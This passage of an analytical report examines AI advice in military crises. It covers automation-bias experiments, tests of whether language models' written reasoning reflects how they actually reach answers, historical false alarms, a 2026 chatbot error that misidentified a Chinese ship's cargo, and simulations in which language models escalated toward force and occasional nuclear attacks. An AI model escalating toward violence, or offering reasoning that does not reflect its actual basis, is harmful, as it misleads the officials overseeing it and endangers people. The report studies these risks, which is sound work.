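Making a judgment before seeing the AI's also has a drawback. In a study of radiologists and cardiologists, those who made their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it when the AI disagreed, or trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who gave 731 people mazes to solve, argue that people benefit more from an explanation when it is easy to follow and the task is hard. In the border example, the software could mark the part of the vehicle it classified as a launch tube and show a picture of a fuel truck beside it, so that the analyst could compare the two in seconds. She could not check a sentence such as "activity is consistent with preparations for an attack" in this way.

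How much explanations help also depends on the system's reputation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found that a more detailed display helped people reject wrong advice when they had been told the software was less reliable. It did not help them do so when the software was highly reliable, possibly because they did not look at the display closely enough. This is discouraging for early warning, where a government would want both a very reliable system and an operator who catches its rare mistakes.

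Confidence scores change which advice people are cautious about, but do not necessarily make them more cautious overall. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, about half the students also saw the software's advice labelled "somewhat confident", which meant it was right 60% of the time, or "highly confident", which meant 90%. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice with the lower score but only 64% of the wrong advice with the higher one. The scores brought no overall gain compared with having none. It was sensible to trust high-confidence advice more, but doing so left the students more exposed to errors labelled highly confident, which could well include a false warning of attack.

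Officers may not open an explanation if it is optional. When Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose, the participants asked for the fuller display on only 41% of missions. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. The stakes were small, so this is weak evidence about how officers would behave in a crisis. Still, officers may leave the explanation unopened when a confident warning on a clear screen makes a mission look easy.

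Two simpler measures have had mixed results. Among 93 people selecting job candidates, those who learned that the system could make mistakes checked its advice more thoroughly, but reminders of their responsibility had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 40 people in which a shorter time for the final decision increased the influence of the AI's suggestion, though participants resisted it better in a task that required spatial reasoning. This experiment gives more direct evidence than the aircraft survey that haste can increase deference, but its sample was small.

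### A language model's account of its reasoning

Explanations appear easiest to get from language models. A staff officer can ask one to explain its assessment that a rival is preparing to attack, and it will produce several clear paragraphs. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

The model generates these steps in the same way as the answer, by predicting what text should come next. They may or may not describe the calculation that decided the answer, though an officer might read them as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers call the steps "faithful" if the answer depended on them.

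One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) did so with multiple-choice questions in eight languages, using four open-weight models. One of its methods was to change a single word of the reasoning. By its measure, only 4% of answers in English depended on the reasoning. The paper proposes that a model working in a language with plenty of training data recalls an answer and keeps it regardless of the written steps. A model might also correct for one wrong word, as a human reader would, so the 4% could be too low.

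*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that such tests are hard to interpret. In its experiment, a model received 500 school mathematics problems, each with correct working followed by a false final line. The model gave the false answer in 63% of cases. A small model, Phi-3-mini, did the same in 47% of 200 cases. A test that corrupts both the steps and the last line may therefore be measuring only the effect of the last line.

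Both papers used exam questions with known answers. A model may rely more on its written reasoning when a question is unfamiliar, such as what a foreign leader intends, because it has no answer to recall. *The Reliance Hypothesis* offers some support for this, since models depended on the reasoning more often in languages in which they were less proficient. Within any one language, however, they depended on it no more for answers with lower confidence. Nobody can therefore assume that a model's written reasoning on a hard question about a crisis will accurately show how it reached its answer.

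A model's wording adds to the difficulty. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models can present invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that measures of faithfulness mostly ignore how readers perceive the reasoning, so even a model that scored well could mislead its users.

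A written chain of thought can still be useful as a list of claims to check. Suppose the model writes that the rival has recalled its ambassador and moved ammunition to the border. The officer can call the embassy and look at the satellite pictures. If both claims are true, they support the warning however the model reached it, and if both are false, she has reason to doubt it. But she cannot learn from the text whether the model would have given the same warning without those claims.

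### Finding out afterwards whether AI contributed

After a mistaken strike, an investigator needs more than a plausible reason for the software's recommendation. The investigator must find out what the software produced, what the officers saw and whether they would have attacked without the recommendation.

Rerunning the software may not answer this. Joseph Chapa told the congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in the input can substantially change a statistical system's output, Military Times reported. The supplier may also have updated the model since the strike. A reliable audit would need a record made at the time, including the input data, the model version, the output on the screen and what each user did next.

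The United States probably does not keep such records consistently. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when officials were asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Hehir argues for binding rules on military AI, and her article does not identify the document or official behind the reply. But Amanda Klasing similarly testified that the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians.

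The law does not require the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to state whether AI contributed. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers instead of governments.

A requirement to report whether AI was involved would be a start, but the public might soon learn very little from it, because Maven is now so widely used that the answer could be yes for nearly every strike. It would be more informative to report which output the officers relied on, whether it was wrong and whether anyone checked it against another source.

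Deeks wants defence departments to commit to open reviews of AI errors, modelled on their reviews of civilian casualties. Anna Mysyshyn would start earlier, by having testers confirm that people can trace a system's decisions throughout its life.

An audit of the software alone would miss some causes. Steve Feldstein pointed out that if commanders have decided how much civilian harm to accept, the machine operates within limits that people set. In Erskine's report, Bianca Baggiarini similarly warns against putting technical transparency ahead of social and political transparency. Investigators might establish which pixels led to a wrong label without asking who approved a rule that let officers act on a single label.

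### What a rival can see

A foreign government has to interpret a strike within hours, without access to any of these records. If a patrol boat fires on a coastguard ship, the ship's government may not know whether the order came from the rival capital, a nervous captain or a captain who believed a false warning on a screen.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who also contributed to Erskine's report, want leaders in a crisis to consider that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. They think AI could help by finding patterns in past and current events that analysts overlook. But if the rival uses AI, leaders also have to consider that a hostile act might result from a software error that nobody in the rival government knows about.

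Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a government believes there is a 5% chance that its rival plans to attack. If the rival does, the chance of an incident like the one with the patrol boat is 80%. If it doesn't, and careful officers check every warning, the chance is 1%. After an incident, the chance that the rival plans to attack is

0.05 × 0.80 ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 81%

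If the rival's crews instead follow faulty software so readily that accidental incidents have a 5% chance, the result is

0.05 × 0.80 ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

The same shots are much weaker evidence of a planned attack in the second case. A government that did not know how the rival's crews used their software would not know which figure to use. The rival's explanation might not help, since a state that was planning to attack could also blame its software to gain time.

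Telling the rival everything in advance would create other dangers. If a warning system raises an alarm when 12 launchers leave a garrison, a rival that knows the threshold can move 11 without setting it off. If the rival knows which images the system was trained on, it can work out how to disguise a launcher as a truck. Deeks suggests that close allies test their AI systems against one another to see how they interact. Rivals could hardly do the same without revealing such details, so they may not find out how their systems interact until a crisis.

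Other contributors to Erskine's report favour partial disclosure. Luba Zatsepina proposes exchanges of data and joint research on AI safety among nuclear states. Benjamin Zala wants regular talks about the dangers and red lines. Governments could probably reveal which actions always need a human order, and how officers confirm one, without helping anyone deceive a sensor. The other side would still have few ways to verify what they revealed.

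If careful officers approve every shot, accidents should become rarer. But if the government convinces its rival of this, any accident that does happen will look more deliberate. In the example, the rival's estimate that the incident was deliberate rises from 46% to 81%. The government would then quickly need convincing evidence that it was a mistake.

Sealed records might provide some of it. When officers log a warning and their response, the government could publish a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the contents. After an incident, it could show that log to its rival and keep the rest secret. The code would prove only that nobody had changed the log since the code was published, so a government planning an attack could still have prepared a false log beforehand. Showing even one log might also reveal to the rival which of its own trucks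 the software mistakes for launchers.

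## What happened when warnings and intelligence were wrong

Experiments can measure how often a person at a screen accepts a wrong answer, but not whether someone else would have caught the mistake before two states started fighting. Real cases offer some evidence. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet officers received false warnings of nuclear attack and dismissed them within minutes. In 1988, the crew of an American cruiser had correct data but still shot down an airliner. The most recent cases come from the 2026 war with Iran, and much about them is still unclear.

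### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike heading for the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. Fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would have directed a nuclear war took off without him.

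NORAD's officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack. None showed a launch, and the alarm was over in about six minutes. Test data simulating a Soviet attack had entered the live warning system. The Air Force later built a separate site for such tests.

On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command falsely showed two missiles coming from submarines, and seconds later they showed many more. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing. The screens cleared, then showed a new attack by land-based missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

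A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused the false alarm. The communications system constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD kept the equipment running to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred three days later.

In both years, officers acted on the machine's output before they had finished checking it, but they took only reversible steps, such as having bomber crews start their engines. These cases are poor examples of automation bias, because taking an alarm seriously while looking for confirmation is close to what calibrated trust would require.

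The checks worked because officers had evidence from the satellites and radars that had not passed through the faulty part of the system, which they could not have got by rechecking the same display.

The episodes still worried people on both sides. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, learned of the 1979 alarm from press reports and wrote to President Carter about the danger of such errors. Marshall Shulman, who advised the US secretary of state on Soviet affairs, wrote privately that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

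Neither the 1979 nor the 1980 false alarm came during a direct confrontation like the one over Cuba in 1962. In such a crisis, officers would have had more reason to expect an attack, and Soviet forces might have noticed American aircraft taking off and responded. The quick recoveries are therefore better evidence about false alarms in ordinary times than about those in a crisis.

### Petrov's judgment in 1983

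By September 1983, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were much worse. On September 1, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Just after midnight on September 26, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more.

Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, decided that the alarm was false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. Petrov later said that he did telephone them, but to report a malfunction. In both versions, he did not report the computer's warning as a real attack.

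Unlike the Americans in 1979, Petrov had no second source when he had to decide. Soviet ground radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, several minutes after launch. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Investigators later concluded that its sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

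Petrov's first reason was a good one and seems to reflect calibrated trust in the warning system. If a real attack would almost never begin with five missiles, a report of five is weak evidence of an attack, even from a fairly reliable system.

However, one correct decision cannot show that Petrov's trust in the system was well calibrated. An officer who distrusted every computer would have made the same correct report that night. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Soviet leaders also feared a small, fast strike on their command centres, and his reasoning could have led him to dismiss a real attack of that kind.

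The outcome may have depended on who was on duty. Petrov was an engineer by training, and he later said that colleagues with a purely military education might have reported the attack as real. Some specialists on Soviet forces doubt that such a report would have led to war, because senior commanders would probably have waited for radar confirmation, but neither claim can be tested.

Keating suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" presumably imagine someone like Petrov. But Petrov had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like and knew his system's weaknesses. Few officers who receive a summary from a language model have either advantage.

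### The crew of the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military code. The military code probably came from another aircraft at the airport, because an operator had left his equipment pointed there.

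Several things might have prevented the mistake. A sailor suggested that the aircraft could be a commercial flight. The cruiser sent radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat, but he didn't challenge the cruiser in time.

The Navy's inquiry concluded that the crew, under fire and expecting an attack, distorted what it saw to fit that expectation. This was not algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because nobody seems to have read the correct altitude and decided that the computer was wrong.

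The display made this mistake easier to make because operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which is hard to do during a battle. An arrow showing the aircraft's vertical direction might have helped more than teaching operators about trust in machines.

The Navy already put human judgment first on Aegis ships, and a crew more willing to overrule the system would not have saved Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can successfully counter automation bias, but that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress.

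Iran believed the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately, but the fighting between the two countries did not widen. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade Iranian leaders that the United States was about to enter that war against them. If so, they misread an accident as a threat, as the theory of inadvertent escalation would predict, but the misreading made them more willing to stop fighting.

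### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In all three Cold War false alarms, the machine reported missiles in flight, which other sensors could soon confirm or rule out. Intelligence about a ship's cargo is harder to check. Such a case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described how a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The article relies on unnamed sources.

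In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.

According to Ynetnews's detailed summary of CNN's account, the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report in the standard format, and sent it out.

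Officials treated the report on the ship's cargo as regular intelligence, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage.

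Commanders had a particular reason to believe this report, because the United States had gone to war vowing to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons and the ship was apparently carrying parts for one. The crew of the Vincennes had likewise been expecting an attack when they mistook an airliner for a fighter.

The analyst's first use of AI produced a false finding, and the second probably did a different kind of harm by making that finding look like any other intelligence report. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, a commander would have known where it came from and might have asked what it was based on.

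Under a general directive, American intelligence analysts are supposed to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. A reader who sees the familiar headings in a report may assume that the analyst did this, but software can fill in those headings without anyone having weighed the sources.

Critics of opaque advice warned about this loss of provenance. The officials who found the mistake needed to know that a chatbot had made the identification and what intelligence it had used, but they did not need to understand how the chatbot worked.

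### What CNN could and could not establish

CNN spoke to four people familiar with the incident, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. Retellings differ on how many of the four supported each detail. Ynetnews attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four, while Hindustan Times attributes the planned interception to four but the boarding party to only two. The best-supported part of the story is therefore that American forces moved to stop the ship, but how close they came is less certain.

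Dozens more articles would not make the account more reliable if they were all based on the same report. A leader who receives two warnings that depend on one satellite feed has the same problem.

CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, which makes the mistake harder to judge, because some goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts working without a chatbot mistook aluminium rocket tubes for parts of uranium centrifuges. A competent person could have made the same error if the Chinese ship carried something similar, but almost anyone who read the manifest should have noticed the mistake if the cargo was furniture.

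The chatbot is also unidentified, and could have been a commercial product or a government system. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". If that is right, one could infer little about the software's reliability from an official label.

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has explained which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. The analyst most likely believed it, but if the analyst had doubts and sent the report anyway, that would not be automation bias.

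The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the case. Inspectors general are internal watchdogs with some independence from the departments they examine.

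Although the senators hold senior positions on the committees that oversee intelligence and defence, their letter cites public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. The letter attributes the false report to Special Operations Command Pacific, but according to CNN, the intelligence started there and an analyst at Special Operations Command wrote the report.

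On 29 October, the senior Democrats on two House committees, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked for a closed briefing by 11 November. They wanted it to cover contracts with AI suppliers, cybersecurity and the rules for keeping AI-related documents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The document rules could matter most, because an investigator would need the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers to reconstruct the mistake. All five legislators belonged to the minority party, which cannot normally compel the Pentagon to answer.

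The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted academics who used the incident to argue for cooperation with the United States on AI safety. In the article, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Shen Yi of Fudan University said the two countries could manage such risks without sharing algorithms or military models. The academics were responding, about half a year after the incident, to CNN's report. In 1979, Brezhnev also learned of an American false alarm from the press, but within days of it.

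### Deference, or a check that worked

Keating writes that the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That description plausibly fits the analyst. Jovchevski and colleagues' stricter definition also requires that the analyst had contrary evidence within reach. Such evidence probably existed, since officials found the error once they looked and the analyst already had intelligence about the manifest. But if identifying the cargo required a nuclear engineer, the analyst may not have been able to recognise that evidence with reasonable effort.

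Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under more pressure to produce reports quickly. They also thought younger analysts, who are used to AI tools, might trust them too readily. The West Point cadets, who are even younger, did fairly well, but they answered before seeing the AI's advice. The analyst apparently asked the chatbot to interpret the material, much as Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers did.

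Automation bias does not explain the commanders' actions well. They seem not to have known that software had identified the cargo, so they can hardly have deferred to it. They trusted an analyst and a familiar kind of report. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless they also knew which reports relied on it.

A more reassuring interpretation is that the system worked. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the operation as merely a misuse of resources, since officials caught the mistake in time. Boarding a ship takes much longer to organise than a response to incoming missiles, and people can call it off until the last moment. Several officials therefore had a chance to ask about the intelligence, and some eventually did.

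This is more reassuring if they asked because a rule requires someone to reopen the original intelligence before American forces board a foreign ship. The next false report would then probably get the same check. It may not if they asked because one officer happened to feel uneasy. Keating notes that nobody has said publicly how officials discovered the error.

The success is only weak evidence that the check was reliable. A check that catches four errors in five would probably have caught this one, but a check that catches only one in five might have too. Officials in the CNN report said there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. That makes it harder to assume that a dependable procedure caught the error, although a general rule about intelligence could have applied whether or not AI was involved.

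The two interpretations are compatible. Deference probably let the error into the report, and a closer look stopped it before anyone boarded the ship. They differ on how often a closer look would catch such an error in time. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. If so, the analyst's mistake was part of a pattern, but without details of the other cases nobody can say how they ended.

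It is also unclear whether AI made the difference. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

An incident in 1993 supports her point about people. American intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until China agreed to a search in a Saudi port. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, but the American government refused to apologise. The mistake did not involve a chatbot, and more experienced people had presumably reviewed the intelligence.

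The false report in 2026 seems to have nearly caused a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers, which could have become a war. The claim that it "almost started a war" was the opinion of one unnamed source. In the Yinhe case in 1993, the United States acted on a false report about a Chinese ship, and the result was lasting anger in Beijing but no fighting. An armed boarding at sea during a war would have been far more dangerous than the agreed search of the Yinhe in port, but the two countries would have exchanged fire only if the crew had resisted or China had retaliated.

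AI may have sped up the path to a mistaken conclusion. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said. In 1993 the dispute lasted long enough for diplomats to arrange an inspection. In 2026 a single analyst could apparently search open and secret sources, reach a conclusion and produce a finished report with very little help. Colleagues who would once have handled the material, and might have questioned it, may never have seen it.

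The senators want standards that would keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report sent to other users. No procedure could guarantee this, just as none has kept human errors out of intelligence. A more practical rule would require someone other than the author to check a report against its original sources before anyone uses it to justify force. This rule would also have applied to the Yinhe.

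The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. Different parts of the armed forces use different tools, with inconsistent instructions. The senators also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, an earlier presidential directive on AI. Nobody has shown that the strategy or the revocation caused the error about the ship, but giving the tools to more analysts will lead to more such errors unless checking also improves.

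### The school in Minab

The missile strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, had a much worse outcome. The war had already begun, so the strike can't show whether a mistake would start one, but it does show how hard it can be to tell what part a machine played. Outdated data, the pace of the campaign and a machine's choice of target are separate explanations, and the evidence for each is different.

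Outdated data is the explanation with the most support. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), citing CNN, wrote that early findings of the military investigation pointed to old information in the target list. CNN also reported that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. This is stronger evidence than speculation about a wall around the school, but it comes from press accounts of unpublished findings.

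The campaign's fast pace is well documented, with American forces striking about 1,000 targets that day, but it is unclear whether haste caused the mistake. If commanders did receive a warning, somebody had noticed the problem before the strike, so a lack of time to find it cannot fully explain the mistake. Haste might still explain why nobody acted on the warning.

There is no public proof that a machine nominated the school as a target. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir changed Maven after the strike so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. The reported change suggests that the company saw a weakness worth fixing, but it does not show that Maven recommended this target or that an officer accepted a recommendation without checking it.

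If the report of an ignored warning is correct, the officers trusted an old target list over a person who questioned it. That would be a common human mistake, whether a person or software had compiled the list. To call Minab a case of automation bias, investigators would have to show that the officers relied on the software's output.

### The errors that stay secret

| Case | Machine's output | What people did | What stopped the error | Best explanation |
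|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Large Soviet attack | Alerted forces and checked sensors | Separate satellite and radar data | Roughly calibrated trust |
| NORAD, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Started bomber engines and checked sensors | Separate satellite and radar data | Roughly calibrated trust |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five American missiles | Reported a false alarm | Petrov's judgment | Calibrated trust or aversion |
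| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Climbing civilian aircraft, correctly tracked | Shot it down | Nothing | Misreading under stress |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Nuclear weapons components | Prepared to board | Late check of the intelligence | Probable over-trust by the analyst, lost provenance |
| Minab, 2026 | Not established | Struck a school | Nothing, despite a reported warning | Probably outdated data |

This table can't give a reliable success rate because it includes only cases that became public, and errors become public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are.

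Failures that leave wreckage are hard to hide, as with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 in 2020 and the Indian BrahMos missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022. Outsiders have nothing to find when someone catches a mistake at a desk. Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s, and the story of the Chinese ship came out only because people talked to journalists.

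Secrecy could make the checks look either worse or better than they are. In an invented example, armed forces make 100 serious intelligence errors and catch 90 of them. If only three of those catches leak but all ten failures become public, outsiders see 13 cases, and the checks appear to work 23% of the time.

Suppose instead that the forces catch only 50 of the 100 errors. Officials leak ten of the catches, perhaps because they are proud of them. Of the 50 errors that led to harm, investigators trace only two to the faulty intelligence. Outsiders then see 12 cases, and the checks appear to work 83% of the time. This undercounting of harmful errors is a concern with AI, because the Pentagon has reportedly been unable to say whether AI played a part in some strikes that killed civilians.

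The problem is even more severe for nuclear warnings. Every known false alarm of a missile attack ended without a nuclear launch, but if one had led to a launch, there might have been no one left to record it. Although the checks have not yet failed completely, the record therefore cannot establish that they are reliable.

The US government has at times kept better records. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that in 18 months NORAD had dealt with 147 alarms serious enough to evaluate as possible attacks, or about one every four days. Real but harmless events, such as missile tests, probably set off many of the alarms, and officers dismissed nearly all of them without alerting any forces. The figure is useful because it includes the alarms that came to nothing.

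No comparable count exists for chatbots in intelligence work, and the number could be large. TechRadar reported that the Pentagon's general chatbot service, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users, who entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a false report that reached people planning an operation, there would have been tens of such reports in that time. Nobody knows the true rate, and it isn't clear whether the analyst in the Chinese ship case used this service.

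The senators asked the inspectors general to look for other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting that the public has not heard about. An inquiry limited to failures would miss the errors that somebody caught, and investigators need those to work out how well the checks perform. It would also depend on analysts admitting mistakes when doing so may harm their careers. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes usually receive some protection from punishment. An intelligence agency could run such a system in secret and still publish the totals.

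## Whether machine advice pushes a crisis towards force

A count of a program's errors would not show whether they favour force or restraint, which matters if officials defer to the program. Suppose a government faces 200 decisions in which a program recommends either force or restraint. Force would be a mistake in half of them, and restraint in the other half. The program is wrong 20 times, and officials follow half of its wrong advice. If the 20 errors divide evenly, the government wrongly uses force five times and wrongly holds back five times. If all 20 favour force, it wrongly uses force ten times and never wrongly holds back.

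The program is right 90% of the time in both cases, so an officer who knew only its overall accuracy could not tell the two cases apart. Wrongly holding back can be disastrous too, but a government can often still attack after waiting, and it cannot undo an attack.

Some researchers have put people in an imagined crisis that involves AI, and others have let language models make the decisions without people. Hardly anyone has combined the two approaches.

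### Officials and wargame players

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran survey experiments with American national security practitioners, the kind of people who might receive such advice. The practitioners considered a crisis between states in which either side's forces could be using AI. In a talk summary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Lin-Greenberg reports that AI use by friendly forces and by rival forces each significantly affected the practitioners' decisions.

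A significant effect could also be a shift towards restraint. An official who distrusts a machine's report of an attack might wait for confirmation, and one who thinks a rival's drone fired by mistake might decide not to retaliate. Still, the result suggests that officials react to a machine's involvement as well as to the facts, and studying only what the software recommends would miss that reaction.

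Unlike a survey, a wargame lets people play opposing sides and respond to each other. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame that Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) ran at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to see how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence. According to the key findings that DefenceTalk reproduces, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. For example, a system that returns fire within a second of a warning shot could start a battle before a captain has had time to ask what the shot meant.

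The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. A government that lets its drones fire without permission gives up some of its power to back down, which can make a threat more believable. But this works only if the rival notices the change, and a software setting is harder to see than a fleet leaving port.

Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially ones meant to calm a crisis. If a government pulled its ships back 50 kilometres as a gesture, a diplomat might see an offer, while software might register only the new position. The accidental escalation occurred in the game, but the claim that machines will misread signals is a prediction. A single game can show that something is possible but not how often it would happen, and the RAND team recommended testing more scenarios.

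Events in RAND's game moved quickly because systems acted on their own, but fast advice shortens a crisis only if the person who receives it also acts quickly. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that human decisions will remain central to crisis management. Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that a single technology is typically an enabler of deterrence failure rather than its main cause.

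Michael Horowitz also thinks the danger depends on which states are in the crisis. The podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) summarises his view that machine-speed conflict is a particular risk for states that cannot be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack. In the transcript, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he warns against sweeping claims that AI will be a disaster for international security, and adds that few people expect AI to make nuclear deterrence more stable.

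### Language models in charge of states

Research on whether language models lean towards force or restraint largely began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations: with no initial conflict, after an invasion and after a cyberattack.

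They measured escalation by giving each action points:

- −2 for de-escalation;
- 0 for keeping things as they are;
- 4 for posturing;
- 12 for non-violent escalation;
- 28 for violence;
- 60 for a nuclear attack.

A model's score for each day was the average of the nations' point totals. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, even though disarmament was an available action.

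Nuclear attacks were rare in most of the runs. They made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. But they made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4-Base is a poor guide to the products that armed forces would buy, but its results show how much avoiding nuclear attacks depends on that later training, which users can sometimes undo.

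The score is a rough measure of danger. With no initial conflict, GPT-4 scored 9.8 without taking a single violent action, while Llama-2-Chat scored only 4.4 despite launching about four nuclear attacks over its ten runs. Judging by the published counts, GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions, and even minor hostile actions add points. Rivera and colleagues therefore also compared the share of each model's actions that were violent, and Llama-2-Chat's was among the highest.

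The set-up probably encouraged conflict as well. Some of the invented nations wanted to change the world order, and the researchers told each model that its actions would have real consequences. They tried several variations but say the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. They also suggest, though nobody has tested this, that models lean towards escalation because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

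### The same crisis for people and models

These results would be less worrying if people behaved the same way. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second of two rounds, the teams had to plan a response after an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

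GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of six playing the same game, 80 times for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

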